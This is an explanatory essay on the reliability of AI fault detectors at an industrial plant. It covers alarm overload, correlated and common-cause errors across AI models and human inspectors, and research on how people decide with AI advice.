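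The probable cause was a pipe fitting that lost its seal when the seabed moved, a hazard the company had failed to manage. The slow shutdown made the spill larger. Afterwards the company added a leak alarm with a tolerance based on past flow patterns and began installing leak-detection software. S&P Global reported in January 2026 that the federal regulator had proposed a $9.6 million penalty, the largest ever in a pipeline safety case.

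The Gulf and San Pedro controllers all kept the oil flowing despite doubtful data, though the San Pedro controllers had eight alarms and the Gulf controller had none. An alarm would probably have made the Gulf controller act sooner, but all of them lacked a rule they would follow when they weren't sure. At San Pedro Bay, the pumps stopped automatically if the pressure fell abnormally low, but for smaller leaks a person had to stop them.

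### How much an AI adds

Suppose an AI judges 1,000 machines every hour with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, like the pump plant's quiet AI. It will raise about five false alarms an hour, which is nearly half of the maximum of 12 and most of the target of about six. Because failures are rare, the AI will be about 99.5% accurate, and whether it catches 60% or 100% of them makes almost no difference to the alarm load.

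In VanCamp's example, the operator already received 7.9 alarms an hour from the console outside floods. Five more an hour would bring that to 12.9, which is above the maximum. At the sensitive setting, with its false alarm rate of 4%, the AI would add 40 an hour. Even if those arrived entirely at random, about one ten-minute period in 13 would have more than ten of them, so the AI alone would keep the operator in a flood about 8% of the time, compared with a target of under 1%.

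A plant can turn this round and give the AI an alarm budget before choosing a threshold:

highest false alarm rate = false alarms allowed per hour / judgments per hour

If the plant allows one false alarm an hour and the AI makes 1,000 judgments an hour, the false alarm rate can't exceed 0.1%. If the AI judges each machine once every eight hours instead of every hour, the limit rises to 0.8%.

Some of the load is avoidable. If one noisy pump sets off the AI every hour for a day, the system can show one alarm instead of 24. The plant can also send forecasts to the maintenance office, so they take up no control-room time. Someone must still deal with them, though, and the crew can open only ten pumps a week.

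### Counting the operator as a layer of protection

Overload matters beyond the alarms that people miss, because safety engineers often rely on those people in their calculations. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often something could go wrong and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails:

accidents per year = upsets per year × chance the operator fails × chance the relief valve fails

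For an illustration, take a vessel that overpressures once in ten years, with a relief valve that fails one time in 100. Engineers commonly assume that a trained operator with a clear alarm and enough time will fail one time in ten. Then the vessel bursts about once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year). If the operator is too busy to respond at all, it is once in 1,000 years. The equipment is identical in both cases. (The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently.)

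Engineers can take credit for an operator's response only if the operator notices the alarm, knows what it means, and has time to carry out the response before the damage occurs. EEMUA has a class of "highly managed alarms", which includes alarms that serve as protective layers. The IChemE Safety Centre adds that engineers should document any credit they take and their reasons for it.

Upsets cause alarm floods, so the operator is most likely to be overloaded just when the calculation depends on a response. Say the operator fails 60% of the time in a flood but 5% of the time on a calm shift, which is the rate a drill on a quiet afternoon would measure. The average failure rate stays below the assumed 10% only if fewer than about one upset in 11 comes with a flood. If half of them do, the average is 32.5%.

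An AI that sends its alarms to the same console can therefore weaken a safeguard unrelated to pumps. If it adds enough false alarms to raise the operator's failure rate from one in ten to one in five, the vessel in the illustration bursts twice as often. The cost of a false alarm in the expected-cost formula should include this added risk, but the figure of 500 covers only opening a sound pump.

### Software that sorts the alarms

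The obvious response is to use more software to group related alarms, rank them or hide the unimportant ones. EEMUA already has an appendix on "intelligent fault detection", covering pattern recognition, neural networks and several kinds of automated reasoning.

The pump plant shows why sorting alarms is attractive. If the crew opens ten of the sensitive AI's 42 flagged pumps at random, it finds 0.43 failures on average, and the week costs about 161,600. If a second AI hides 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones, the crew gets about six alarms and opens every flagged pump. It then finds 1.7 failures on average, and the week costs about 31,000.

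Most of that gain arises because the crew doesn't have time to open all 42 pumps. If it did, the calculation would be the same as for mechanics who check alarms before acting, and the second AI would be worth having only if it hid fewer than about 10% of the true alarms.

Grouping alarms carries its own risk. At Marshall, the analyst wrongly attributed all the alarms to column separation, and that single label led to all eleven being dismissed. Separately, each had at least been a reminder. At San Pedro Bay, the software wrongly placed the leak at the platform, and the crew spent the evening looking there. According to the company's spill plan, location estimates were less accurate for smaller leaks. The airport screeners who overlooked knives were misled in much the same way as the crew.

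Sorting software that learns from operators' past decisions would also learn their mistakes. If it had been trained on how the Edmonton control room handled leak alarms around shutdowns, it might well have learned to hide those alarms. A tolerance based on past flow patterns, like the one in the Gulf pipeline's new alarm, has a milder form of the same weakness, because it works only if the past patterns were normal.

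Ranking alarms is safer than suppressing them, because an operator with enough time can still read the whole list. During an alarm flood, operators don't have that time, and an alarm at the bottom of a long list is nearly as invisible as a suppressed one. EEMUA's guidance includes an example of a hazard study for suppression, in which a team reviews the plant's operating modes and the alarms to be suppressed before the change takes effect.

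After that, the plant has to keep a record of what the software hid and check it after every breakdown. Even then, it learns only slowly how many true alarms the software hides. At the pump plant, software that hid 5% of the true alarms would hide about five a year, and software that hid 10% would hide about nine. After one year the plant could easily mistake one rate for the other, though a crew that could open every flagged pump would see a clear saving at 5% and none at 10%.

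## When errors happen together

An operator can handle 100 alarms spread over a day but not 100 in ten minutes. Missed failures can also cluster. The sensitive AI's 10% miss rate could mean one breakdown every few weeks, or none for a long time and then several in the same week. The difference matters when a plant has few spares, when one check exists to catch another's mistakes, or when the same system runs at many sites.

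Suppose two pumps are about to fail each week, one is the standby for the other, and the plant stops if both break down. The inspectors miss 20% of failing pumps and the AI misses 10%.

| | Weeks with no miss | Weeks with one miss | Weeks with both missed | Average misses a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, independent misses | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.4 |
| Sensitive AI, independent misses | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |
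| Sensitive AI, misses always coincide | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.2 |

The two AI rows have the same hit rate, accuracy and expected cost by the earlier formula, but the plant stops about once every two years in one and about five times a year in the other. With the inspectors, it stops about twice a year.

The AI's misses could easily coincide. A pump and its standby are often the same model and age, and in the same room. If both develop a kind of wear that wasn't in the AI's training data, the AI will probably miss it in both.

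### The chance of missing both

If the miss rate is *q* and the two misses are independent, the chance of missing both is *q* × *q*. If they are not independent, the chance also depends on their correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for misses that always happen together.

Give each pump the number 1 if the AI misses it and 0 if the AI catches it. The two numbers multiply to 1 only when the AI misses both, so the average of their product is the chance of missing both. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, *q*², plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and a number that is 1 with probability *q* and otherwise 0 has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). So

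P(both missed) = *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

For the sensitive AI, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which reaches the inspectors' 4% when the correlation ρ is one third. If the correlation is any higher, the AI misses half as many pumps as the inspectors but stops the plant more often.

Whether that should change the decision depends on how much a stoppage costs. If the crew acts on every alarm, the AI costs 15,010 a week less than the inspectors. If its misses always coincide, it stops the plant in six more weeks out of every hundred. The saving then disappears if a stoppage costs more than about 250,000 (15,010 / 0.06) in addition to the cost of the two breakdowns. At a correlation of 0.5, a stoppage would have to cost about a million to cancel the saving.

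The plant could also let the AI judge one pump of each pair and the inspectors the other. If the AI's misses are independent of the inspectors', the plant stops in 2% of weeks (0.1 × 0.2), however strongly the AI's own misses correlate with each other. The split costs 7,505 a week more than using the AI for everything. If the AI's misses on the two pumps would always coincide, the split is worth it when a stoppage costs more than about 94,000.

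The plant's operators can't quickly learn how correlated the misses are. The plant would stop about once every two years if the misses were independent and about twice a year if their correlation were one third, so one year's record could easily fit either case. The operators would learn more by replaying old sensor data from past failures and checking whether the misses cluster by pump model, type of fault or date.

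### Common-cause failure

When one cause defeats several safeguards at once, reliability engineers call it a **common-cause failure**. For example, two pressure sensors may both give wrong readings because they sit on the same blocked pipe or because the same technician set them wrongly. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

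A standard way to estimate the risk is the **beta factor**, β, the share of a check's failures whose cause also disables its partner. If each check fails with probability *q*, then

P(both fail) = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. Suppose two checks each fail one time in 100. If they are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. With a beta factor of 10%, both fail about 10.8 times in 10,000 (0.001 + 0.000081), which is nearly eleven times as often, and almost all of that comes from the first term. A third check of the same type hardly helps if the shared cause disables it as well. All three would still fail together about one time in 1,000, compared with one in a million if they were independent.

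When failures are rare, β plays nearly the same role as the correlation ρ in the pump formula. Engineers often estimate β by judgment, from things like how far apart the checks are, whether they have different designs and whether the same people maintain them.

If an AI alarm and an automatic shutdown read the same pressure sensor, a stuck sensor can make both fail at once. Testing can rarely establish whether two checks share a cause of failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Confirming that two checks fail together at most once in 10,000 demands would take tens of thousands of trials.

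### Separately written programs

An old idea for making software reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed together.

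Students who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes, even at different universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson found no fault with the specification and blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared mistakes.

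In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test software on their own. They combined 23 models, run through five coding tools, with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 test cases. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, against 115 expected.

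Most failures came from one geometry check, in which the program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Agents from different companies, writing in different languages, made this mistake.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted how often the majority was wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

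The results behind these averages were uneven, though. One program was responsible for 10,469 of the failures, more than half the total, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting one bad program. About two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, which is hardly better than a typical faulty program. Voting removes unusual errors but not common ones, and in these groups two members usually shared the same mistake.

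Both experiments used a single specification with an exact right answer. Three fault detectors reading the same vibration signal in a plant would share the sensor's errors as well as any mistakes in the software, so these results probably don't give an upper limit on the correlation.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Plants could also try to get independent judgments by using AI models from different companies. The best evidence on whether this works comes from studies of language models.

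*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for company and, where known, size and basic design.

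That trend is worrying for anyone who hopes that better models will also be better at checking each other. But some of it may have a less worrying cause. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to being right, and better models may prefer those. The 60% is also not the ρ of the pump formula. There is only one way to be wrong about a missed pump, so two AIs that both miss it always agree. The plant needs to know how often both miss it.

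Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something closer to ρ. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent voters that *n* correlated voters are worth is

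effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. However many such models join the panel, it can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independence predicts fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel got 72.0% right and the best single model 71.8%.

A panel of judges can be useful even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on labels for online shopping. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36, which made the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it still did better than any judge in it.

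Suppose two pump AIs were as strongly linked as Kohli's models and each missed 10% of failures. Both would miss 4.5% of failures, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The second AI would still prevent more than half of the breakdowns the first one missed, though it would add false alarms. The true figure for pumps could be higher or lower. Kohli tested only language tasks, some with answers that people dispute, while a mechanic can open a pump to check its condition.

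The same limit applies when many AIs act rather than vote. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied language models as traders in a simulated market. They split each trade into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a leftover part. If the leftover part has variance σ² and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the variance of the average of *N* traders is

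variance = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so the variance can't fall below ρσ². Dividing σ² by this variance gives the formula for effective votes. In their data, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half the variance.

Ross and colleagues also found, in a sample of only seven models, that pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated leftover errors. More capable models might also have smaller errors, and the floor rises only if the correlation grows faster than the variance shrinks.

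In the simulated market, similar behaviour was useful at first. Replacing random traders with language models moved the price closer to the true value. Then the researchers gave every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only language models were trading, the price error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. In a plant, the nearest equivalent might be a wrong service bulletin that reaches the AI at every site. Ross and colleagues leave open whether their results hold outside finance.

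### People have blind spots in common too

Human errors are correlated too, so it would be unfair to compare correlated AIs with humans assumed to err independently. In the missile programs, people made the same mistakes without ever meeting. Inspectors at one plant often learned from the same manual and use the same instruments, and noise from a compressor could easily hide faults in both of the pumps next to it.

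If the inspectors' own misses have a correlation of ρₕ, the sensitive AI stops the plant more often than they do only when its correlation is above

ρ = 0.33 + 1.78ρₕ

With a correlation of 0.2 among the inspectors' misses, the AI's break-even correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.69. If the inspectors' correlation is above about 0.38, the AI is safer on this count even if its misses always coincide.

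The available measurements suggest that people's errors are less correlated than those of language models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies forecast 568 events with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters usually found 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the 0.77 is unavoidable, because every forecaster gets a surprising event wrong in the same direction. The comparison is also indirect, because the human figures come from separate research. Kohli estimated that ten people are worth between 4 and 6 effective votes, against about 2 for the nine models. But that estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and their majority also defined the right answer.

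The models may also have inherited some of their errors from people. Across five topics, which is very few, Spiro found that the models' biases resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. A pump AI trained on inspectors' past reports could inherit their blind spots too, and the split between AI and inspectors would then protect the plant less than we would expect from the 2%.

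None of these figures come from maintenance inspectors. A plant that wants to know how its inspectors' misses correlate would have to measure that, the same way it would for the AI.

### One system at every site

Suppose a company runs the pump AI at 20 plants, and at each plant a fault stops the AI from catching anything in 2% of weeks. On average, the company loses about 21 plant-weeks of monitoring a year. If the faults are independent, five or more plants will lose monitoring in the same week about once in 500 years. If all the plants run the same software and the fault is in the software, all 20 will lose monitoring together about once a year.

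The average is the same, so a comparison at any single plant would show no difference. But if the company has spare pumps and repair crews for four plants at a time, independent faults almost never use them all, while the software fault does every year.

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan named this problem **algorithmic monoculture** in 2021. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe it as the tendency of models that share components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs. They show mathematically that training several models on the same data can reduce the risk that all of them fail when the error comes from chance within the training process, but not when the data contain no example of a rare case.

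Suppose one pump failure in 500 is caused by a certain kind of bearing fault, and two suppliers train their AI on the same set of 500 failures. The chance that the set contains no such fault is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case both suppliers would miss it. If each supplier had its own 500 failures, the chance that both sets lacked the fault would be about 13.5%.

However, if the suppliers pooled their data and both trained on all 1,000 failures, the chance that the fault is missing would also be about 13.5%. The pooled data would do better in the other cases too, because with separate data there is a 47% chance that one supplier has examples of the fault and the other doesn't. So sharing data can remove blind spots as well as spread them. (This assumes that one example is enough to learn from, which is optimistic.)

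People often answer worries about monoculture by saying that an engineer can fix a shared error everywhere at once, while each human has to be retrained separately. The 2026 record of Waymo's driverless taxis gives this argument a little support. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June and had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human crash rate in that comparison excludes freeways.

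On 21 May, Waymo suspended freeway rides across the United States while it updated its software (Reuters, *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes*, 2026). The fault let cars drive at speed into freeway construction zones, according to the regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered all 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*). By the end of July, the update was done and the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

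In November, Waymo cars drove into a construction zone again. California banned them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them, including Arizona, Texas and Florida, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. A second recall covered 4,488 cars and still had no final fix in late November, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026).

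The summer update reached thousands of cars within weeks, which no driver-training programme could match. But the fault came back, and the whole freeway service stopped again. When a human taxi driver ends up in a construction zone, a regulator can suspend that driver and leave the others on the road.

A company with 20 plants can limit the damage by installing each update at one plant first and keeping the old version ready. That would catch an update that breaks the AI outright. It would do little against a blind spot for a rare fault, because that fault might not occur at the first plant for years.

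### When shared errors do no harm

If losses simply add up, correlation between errors doesn't change the average loss. When each missed pump costs 100,000 regardless of the others, the sensitive AI costs an average of 39,960 a week whether or not its misses coincide. Correlation across the 20 plants doesn't matter either if each has its own spares and crew and the company can afford an occasional very bad week.

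False alarms add up in the same way until there are more than the crew has time to check. The quiet AI raises about five a week, well within the ten pumps the crew can open. Suppose a cold spell changes how all the pumps vibrate, so the AI raises 50 false alarms in one week out of ten and none in the others. The average is still five a week, but in the bad week the crew can open only ten of the roughly 51 flagged pumps, so any failing pump the AI has caught will probably go unopened.

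Correlation between models can even help. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, companies used language models to rank job applicants. When 20 companies each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with almost none if the rankings had been random. Yet the companies hired the best people when they used the newest models, which were more correlated with each other than randomly chosen models were, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found a job also got one they liked better when all the companies used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

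If the pumps have no standbys, a single breakdown stops the plant. With the sensitive AI, the plant stops in 19% of weeks when the AI's misses are independent but in only 10% when they always coincide, because two breakdowns in the same week stop the plant once rather than twice. Most plants have some pumps with standbys and some without, so the same correlation can make one production line safer and another more dangerous.

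## When a person decides with the AI's advice

The AI and the inspectors may miss the same failing pumps or different ones. When an inspector sees the AI's score before deciding, the score can correct the inspector's mistake only if the AI hasn't made the same one.

The benefit of the AI's advice varies a great deal. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did several tasks with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice, so they would have done better to copy the AI. At classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either the people or the AI did alone.

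Counting cases shows why the two separate accuracies don't settle the matter. If the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, then

pair's accuracy = share both get right + (share only the person gets right × chance the person holds firm) + (share only the AI gets right × chance the person switches)

Suppose an inspector gets 80 of 100 cases right and the AI gets 90. If they never err on the same case, both are right on 70 cases, only the inspector is right on 10, and only the AI is right on 20. Together they can score anywhere from 70%, if the inspector picks the wrong answer every time they disagree, to 100%, if the inspector always picks the right one. If the inspector instead errs on every case the AI gets wrong, the range is only 80% to 90%.

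### Counting the same evidence twice

At the pump plant, the crew should open a pump when the evidence is more than 2.5 times as common among failing pumps as among sound ones. Suppose an inspector hears a rattle that is twice as common among failing pumps, and the AI reports a temperature pattern that is also twice as common among them. Neither sign is enough alone. If the two are independent, the combination is four times as common among failing pumps, and the crew should open the pump. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a similar case in medicine, where a disease is so rare that neither the doctor nor the AI could be confident enough alone to start treatment.

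If the AI's warning comes from a microphone that picked up the same rattle, the evidence is still only twice as common among failing pumps. An inspector who multiplies anyway, counting the rattle twice, will open a pump that should have stayed shut. Economists call this mistake of treating shared evidence as independent **correlation neglect**.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model of it. Evidence comes in small pieces called cues, and four quantities determine how well the pair does:

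- **Capability** (τ) measures how much evidence the person or the AI has. With equally informative cues, it is proportional to the number of cues.
- **Overlap** (λ) is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.
- **Trust** (β) is the weight the person puts on the AI's evidence, compared with the weight it deserves. Below 1 is under-trust and above 1 is over-trust.
- **Awareness** (α) is how much of the overlap the person allows for, from 0 (complete correlation neglect) to 1.

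Someone working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a ratio of signal to noise into a probability. For a person with an AI and no awareness of the overlap,

pair's accuracy = Φ( (τₕ + βτₐ) / √(2(τₕ + β(β + 2λ)τₐ)) )

where τₕ is the person's capability and τₐ the AI's. Overlap appears only in the bottom half, so it adds noise and no signal.

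Suppose a person with 100 cues is right 76.0% of the time when deciding alone. The person also has 90% of the AI's cues, trusts the AI fully, and ignores the overlap.

| AI's cues | New to the person | AI alone | Pair | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 58.8% | 75.4% | Person alone |
| 30 | 3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | Person alone |
| 80 | 8 | 73.6% | 76.0% | Person and pair tie |
| 100 | 10 | 76.0% | 76.6% | Pair |
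| 110 | 11 | 77.1% | 76.9% | AI alone |

Increasing the AI's cues from 10 to 30 makes the AI much more accurate, but makes the person and the AI together slightly less accurate. With 30 cues, the AI's advice draws on three cues the person lacks and 27 the person already has, so the person counts those 27 twice. If those 27 point the wrong way, they have twice the influence they should, and the three new cues are too few to make up for it.

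These are the model's three regions. Kong and colleagues call them impairment (the person alone does best), complementarity (the pair does best) and automation (the AI alone does best). In the illustration, the boundaries lie at 80 and about 107 cues. In general, the pair beats the person when

τₐ / τₕ > (β + 2λ − 2) / β

With full trust, the right-hand side is 2λ − 1, so any AI helps if the person already has at most half of its cues. At 50% overlap, the person and the AI together also outperform the AI alone until the AI has about 162 cues.

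The loss in the table is less than one percentage point, but over-trust makes it larger. If the person gave the 30-cue AI double weight, the pair's accuracy would fall to 73.4%. With half weight, it would be 75.8%, so some distrust protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know. Distrust lowers accuracy when the AI is strong and has a lot to add. With 200 cues and 10% overlap, the AI alone is right 84.1% of the time, and the pair is right 87.5% of the time if the person fully trusts the AI. If the person gives the AI 0.285 of the weight it deserves, the pair's accuracy falls to 83.7%, below that of the AI alone.

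All these figures are for a setting where the two kinds of error are equally bad and half the cases are failures. A version for unequal shares has the same three regions only if the shares aren't too lopsided, and one failure in 500 is very lopsided.

### What the test showed

Kong and colleagues estimated the figure of 0.285 from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two AI models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They analysed only the cases in which a worker answered alone, saw the AI recommend a definite option and then answered again, which left 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

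The AI's advice raised workers' average accuracy from 61% to 82%. But workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. With Llama, workers scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, too close to tell which was better. Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that followed whichever answer was more likely to be right, the worker's or the AI's. The rule raised accuracy with GPT-4o to 87.7%, choosing GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, while workers had chosen it in 70%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule could not use.

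The data did not determine awareness, since one method estimated it at 0.32 and another at 1, the highest possible value. Kong and colleagues could rule out complete neglect, but the exact boundaries between the regions assume it. The overlap estimates also varied by method. The method they prefer gave 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, while the other gave 48% and 37%. With trust as low as 0.285, impairment requires an overlap above about 86%, so this experiment couldn't have shown a better AI making the pair worse, which remains a prediction.

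The same six researchers had published *A Bayesian Framework* in February 2026. It splits the benefit of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of what the AI adds to the person's own information − penalty for using it badly

The February framework works for any measure of loss, including one that counts a miss as 200 false alarms, so it suits the pump plant better than a model of accuracy does. The November model adds trust as a separate quantity. In the February framework, a pair with high overlap is never the best option, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person to the AI. In the November model with equal shares, this happens only when the AI adds nothing new.

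### How the average pair does

The workers with GPT-4o did better than people alone and worse than the AI alone, which is the most common result elsewhere. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone. Pairs did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

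In more than 95% of these comparisons, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. Part of the average shortfall could be an artefact, because the better of two noisy scores is often better partly by luck. But that can't easily explain a gap as large as 0.54.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The shortfall estimate is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated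 process.

Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across studies, not a tested effect, but it is consistent with the 2024 analysis, in which only three experiments had divided the work in advance.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

A plant can also hide the AI's answer from the person who judges first. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simple version. A person and an AI judge each case separately, their verdict stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. They compared this procedure with people who had seen the AI's advice, using ten existing datasets on topics such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The procedure was more accurate on all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average.

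The gain came from cases where the AI and the person disagreed. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong. People with advice switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time in these cases, while a second person who hadn't seen the advice picked the right answer 71% of the time, which adds about 8 correct decisions per 100 cases. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right. People with advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person chose that answer only 47% of the time, which loses about 4 correct decisions per 100 cases.

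On average, people stuck to their own judgment too often, and the procedure works by taking the choice away from a person who does so. It needs a competent second person. People alone were barely better than a coin flip at spotting fake hotel reviews, and on that task advice with an explanation sometimes did better than the procedure. The procedure also takes more labour, because the second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues tested it by combining judgments that people had already made for other studies, not by running it live.

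At the pump plant, tie-breaks would be much rarer, because nearly all pumps are sound and are usually judged sound. If an inspector and the sensitive AI err independently, they disagree on about 68 pumps a week. With a second, equally good and independent inspector to settle those, the plant would miss 0.14 failures and raise 3.2 false alarms a week. This would cost about 16,000 before paying the second inspector, compared with 39,960 for the sensitive AI alone. The saving depends almost entirely on how much the second inspector's judgments differ from the first's. If the second always hears what the first heard, every tie-break goes the first inspector's way, and the cost is the inspectors' usual 54,970.

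### Less effort with a better AI

Advice can also change how hard people work on a case. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 CVs, and he had the applicants' test scores for comparison. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right 75% of the time, one that was right 85% of the time, an almost perfect one, or no AI, and told those who got an AI how good it was.

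He argues that a person makes an effort only when the AI's recommendation leaves enough doubt to justify it. A better AI leaves less doubt, so the person checks less and catches fewer of its remaining mistakes. In his model, a better AI can therefore make the final decisions worse. But the model assumes that anyone who makes an effort gets the right answer, and the real recruiters working without an AI were right only 72% of the time.

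Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each CV as recruiters with no AI, roughly 20 seconds, while those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds more. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters work harder, rather than the stronger one making them work less.

The evidence on accuracy is weak. Recruiters with the weaker AI got 75% of their yes-or-no decisions right and those with the stronger AI got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Only a score that also took account of the recruiters' stated confidence favoured the weaker AI, with a p-value of about 0.05. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the descriptions of the two AIs also differed in wording, such as "a few mistakes" against "some mistakes", so the cause could be something other than the AI's quality.

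Collins also notes that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, about ten points more than they managed. Even recruiters with the almost perfect AI, who knew it was right more than 99% of the time, followed only about 85% of its recommendations. So the experiment that people cite as evidence of over-reliance also shows a lot of under-reliance, and people who put in little effort can still overrule the AI too often.

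### When the AI takes the easy cases

An obvious way to divide the work is to let the AI clear the pumps that are plainly sound and leave the doubtful ones to the inspectors. Suppose the inspectors are right on 99% of 900 easy pumps and 79% of 100 hard ones, or their usual 97% overall. Once the AI takes the easy pumps, the inspectors' accuracy drops to 79%, although they are as good as before. A manager who compares that 79% with the AI's accuracy on the easy pumps will conclude that the AI should replace the inspectors entirely.

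Their skill may also actually decline. They now examine a tenth as many pumps and rarely hear a normal one, and hearing normal pumps is how they learned what an abnormal one sounds like. If the AI fails, they will have to go back to judging all 1,000.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 essay about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever was too hard to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, but operators need more skill than they did before automation because they take over when something unusual has gone wrong. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may require the most spending on training.

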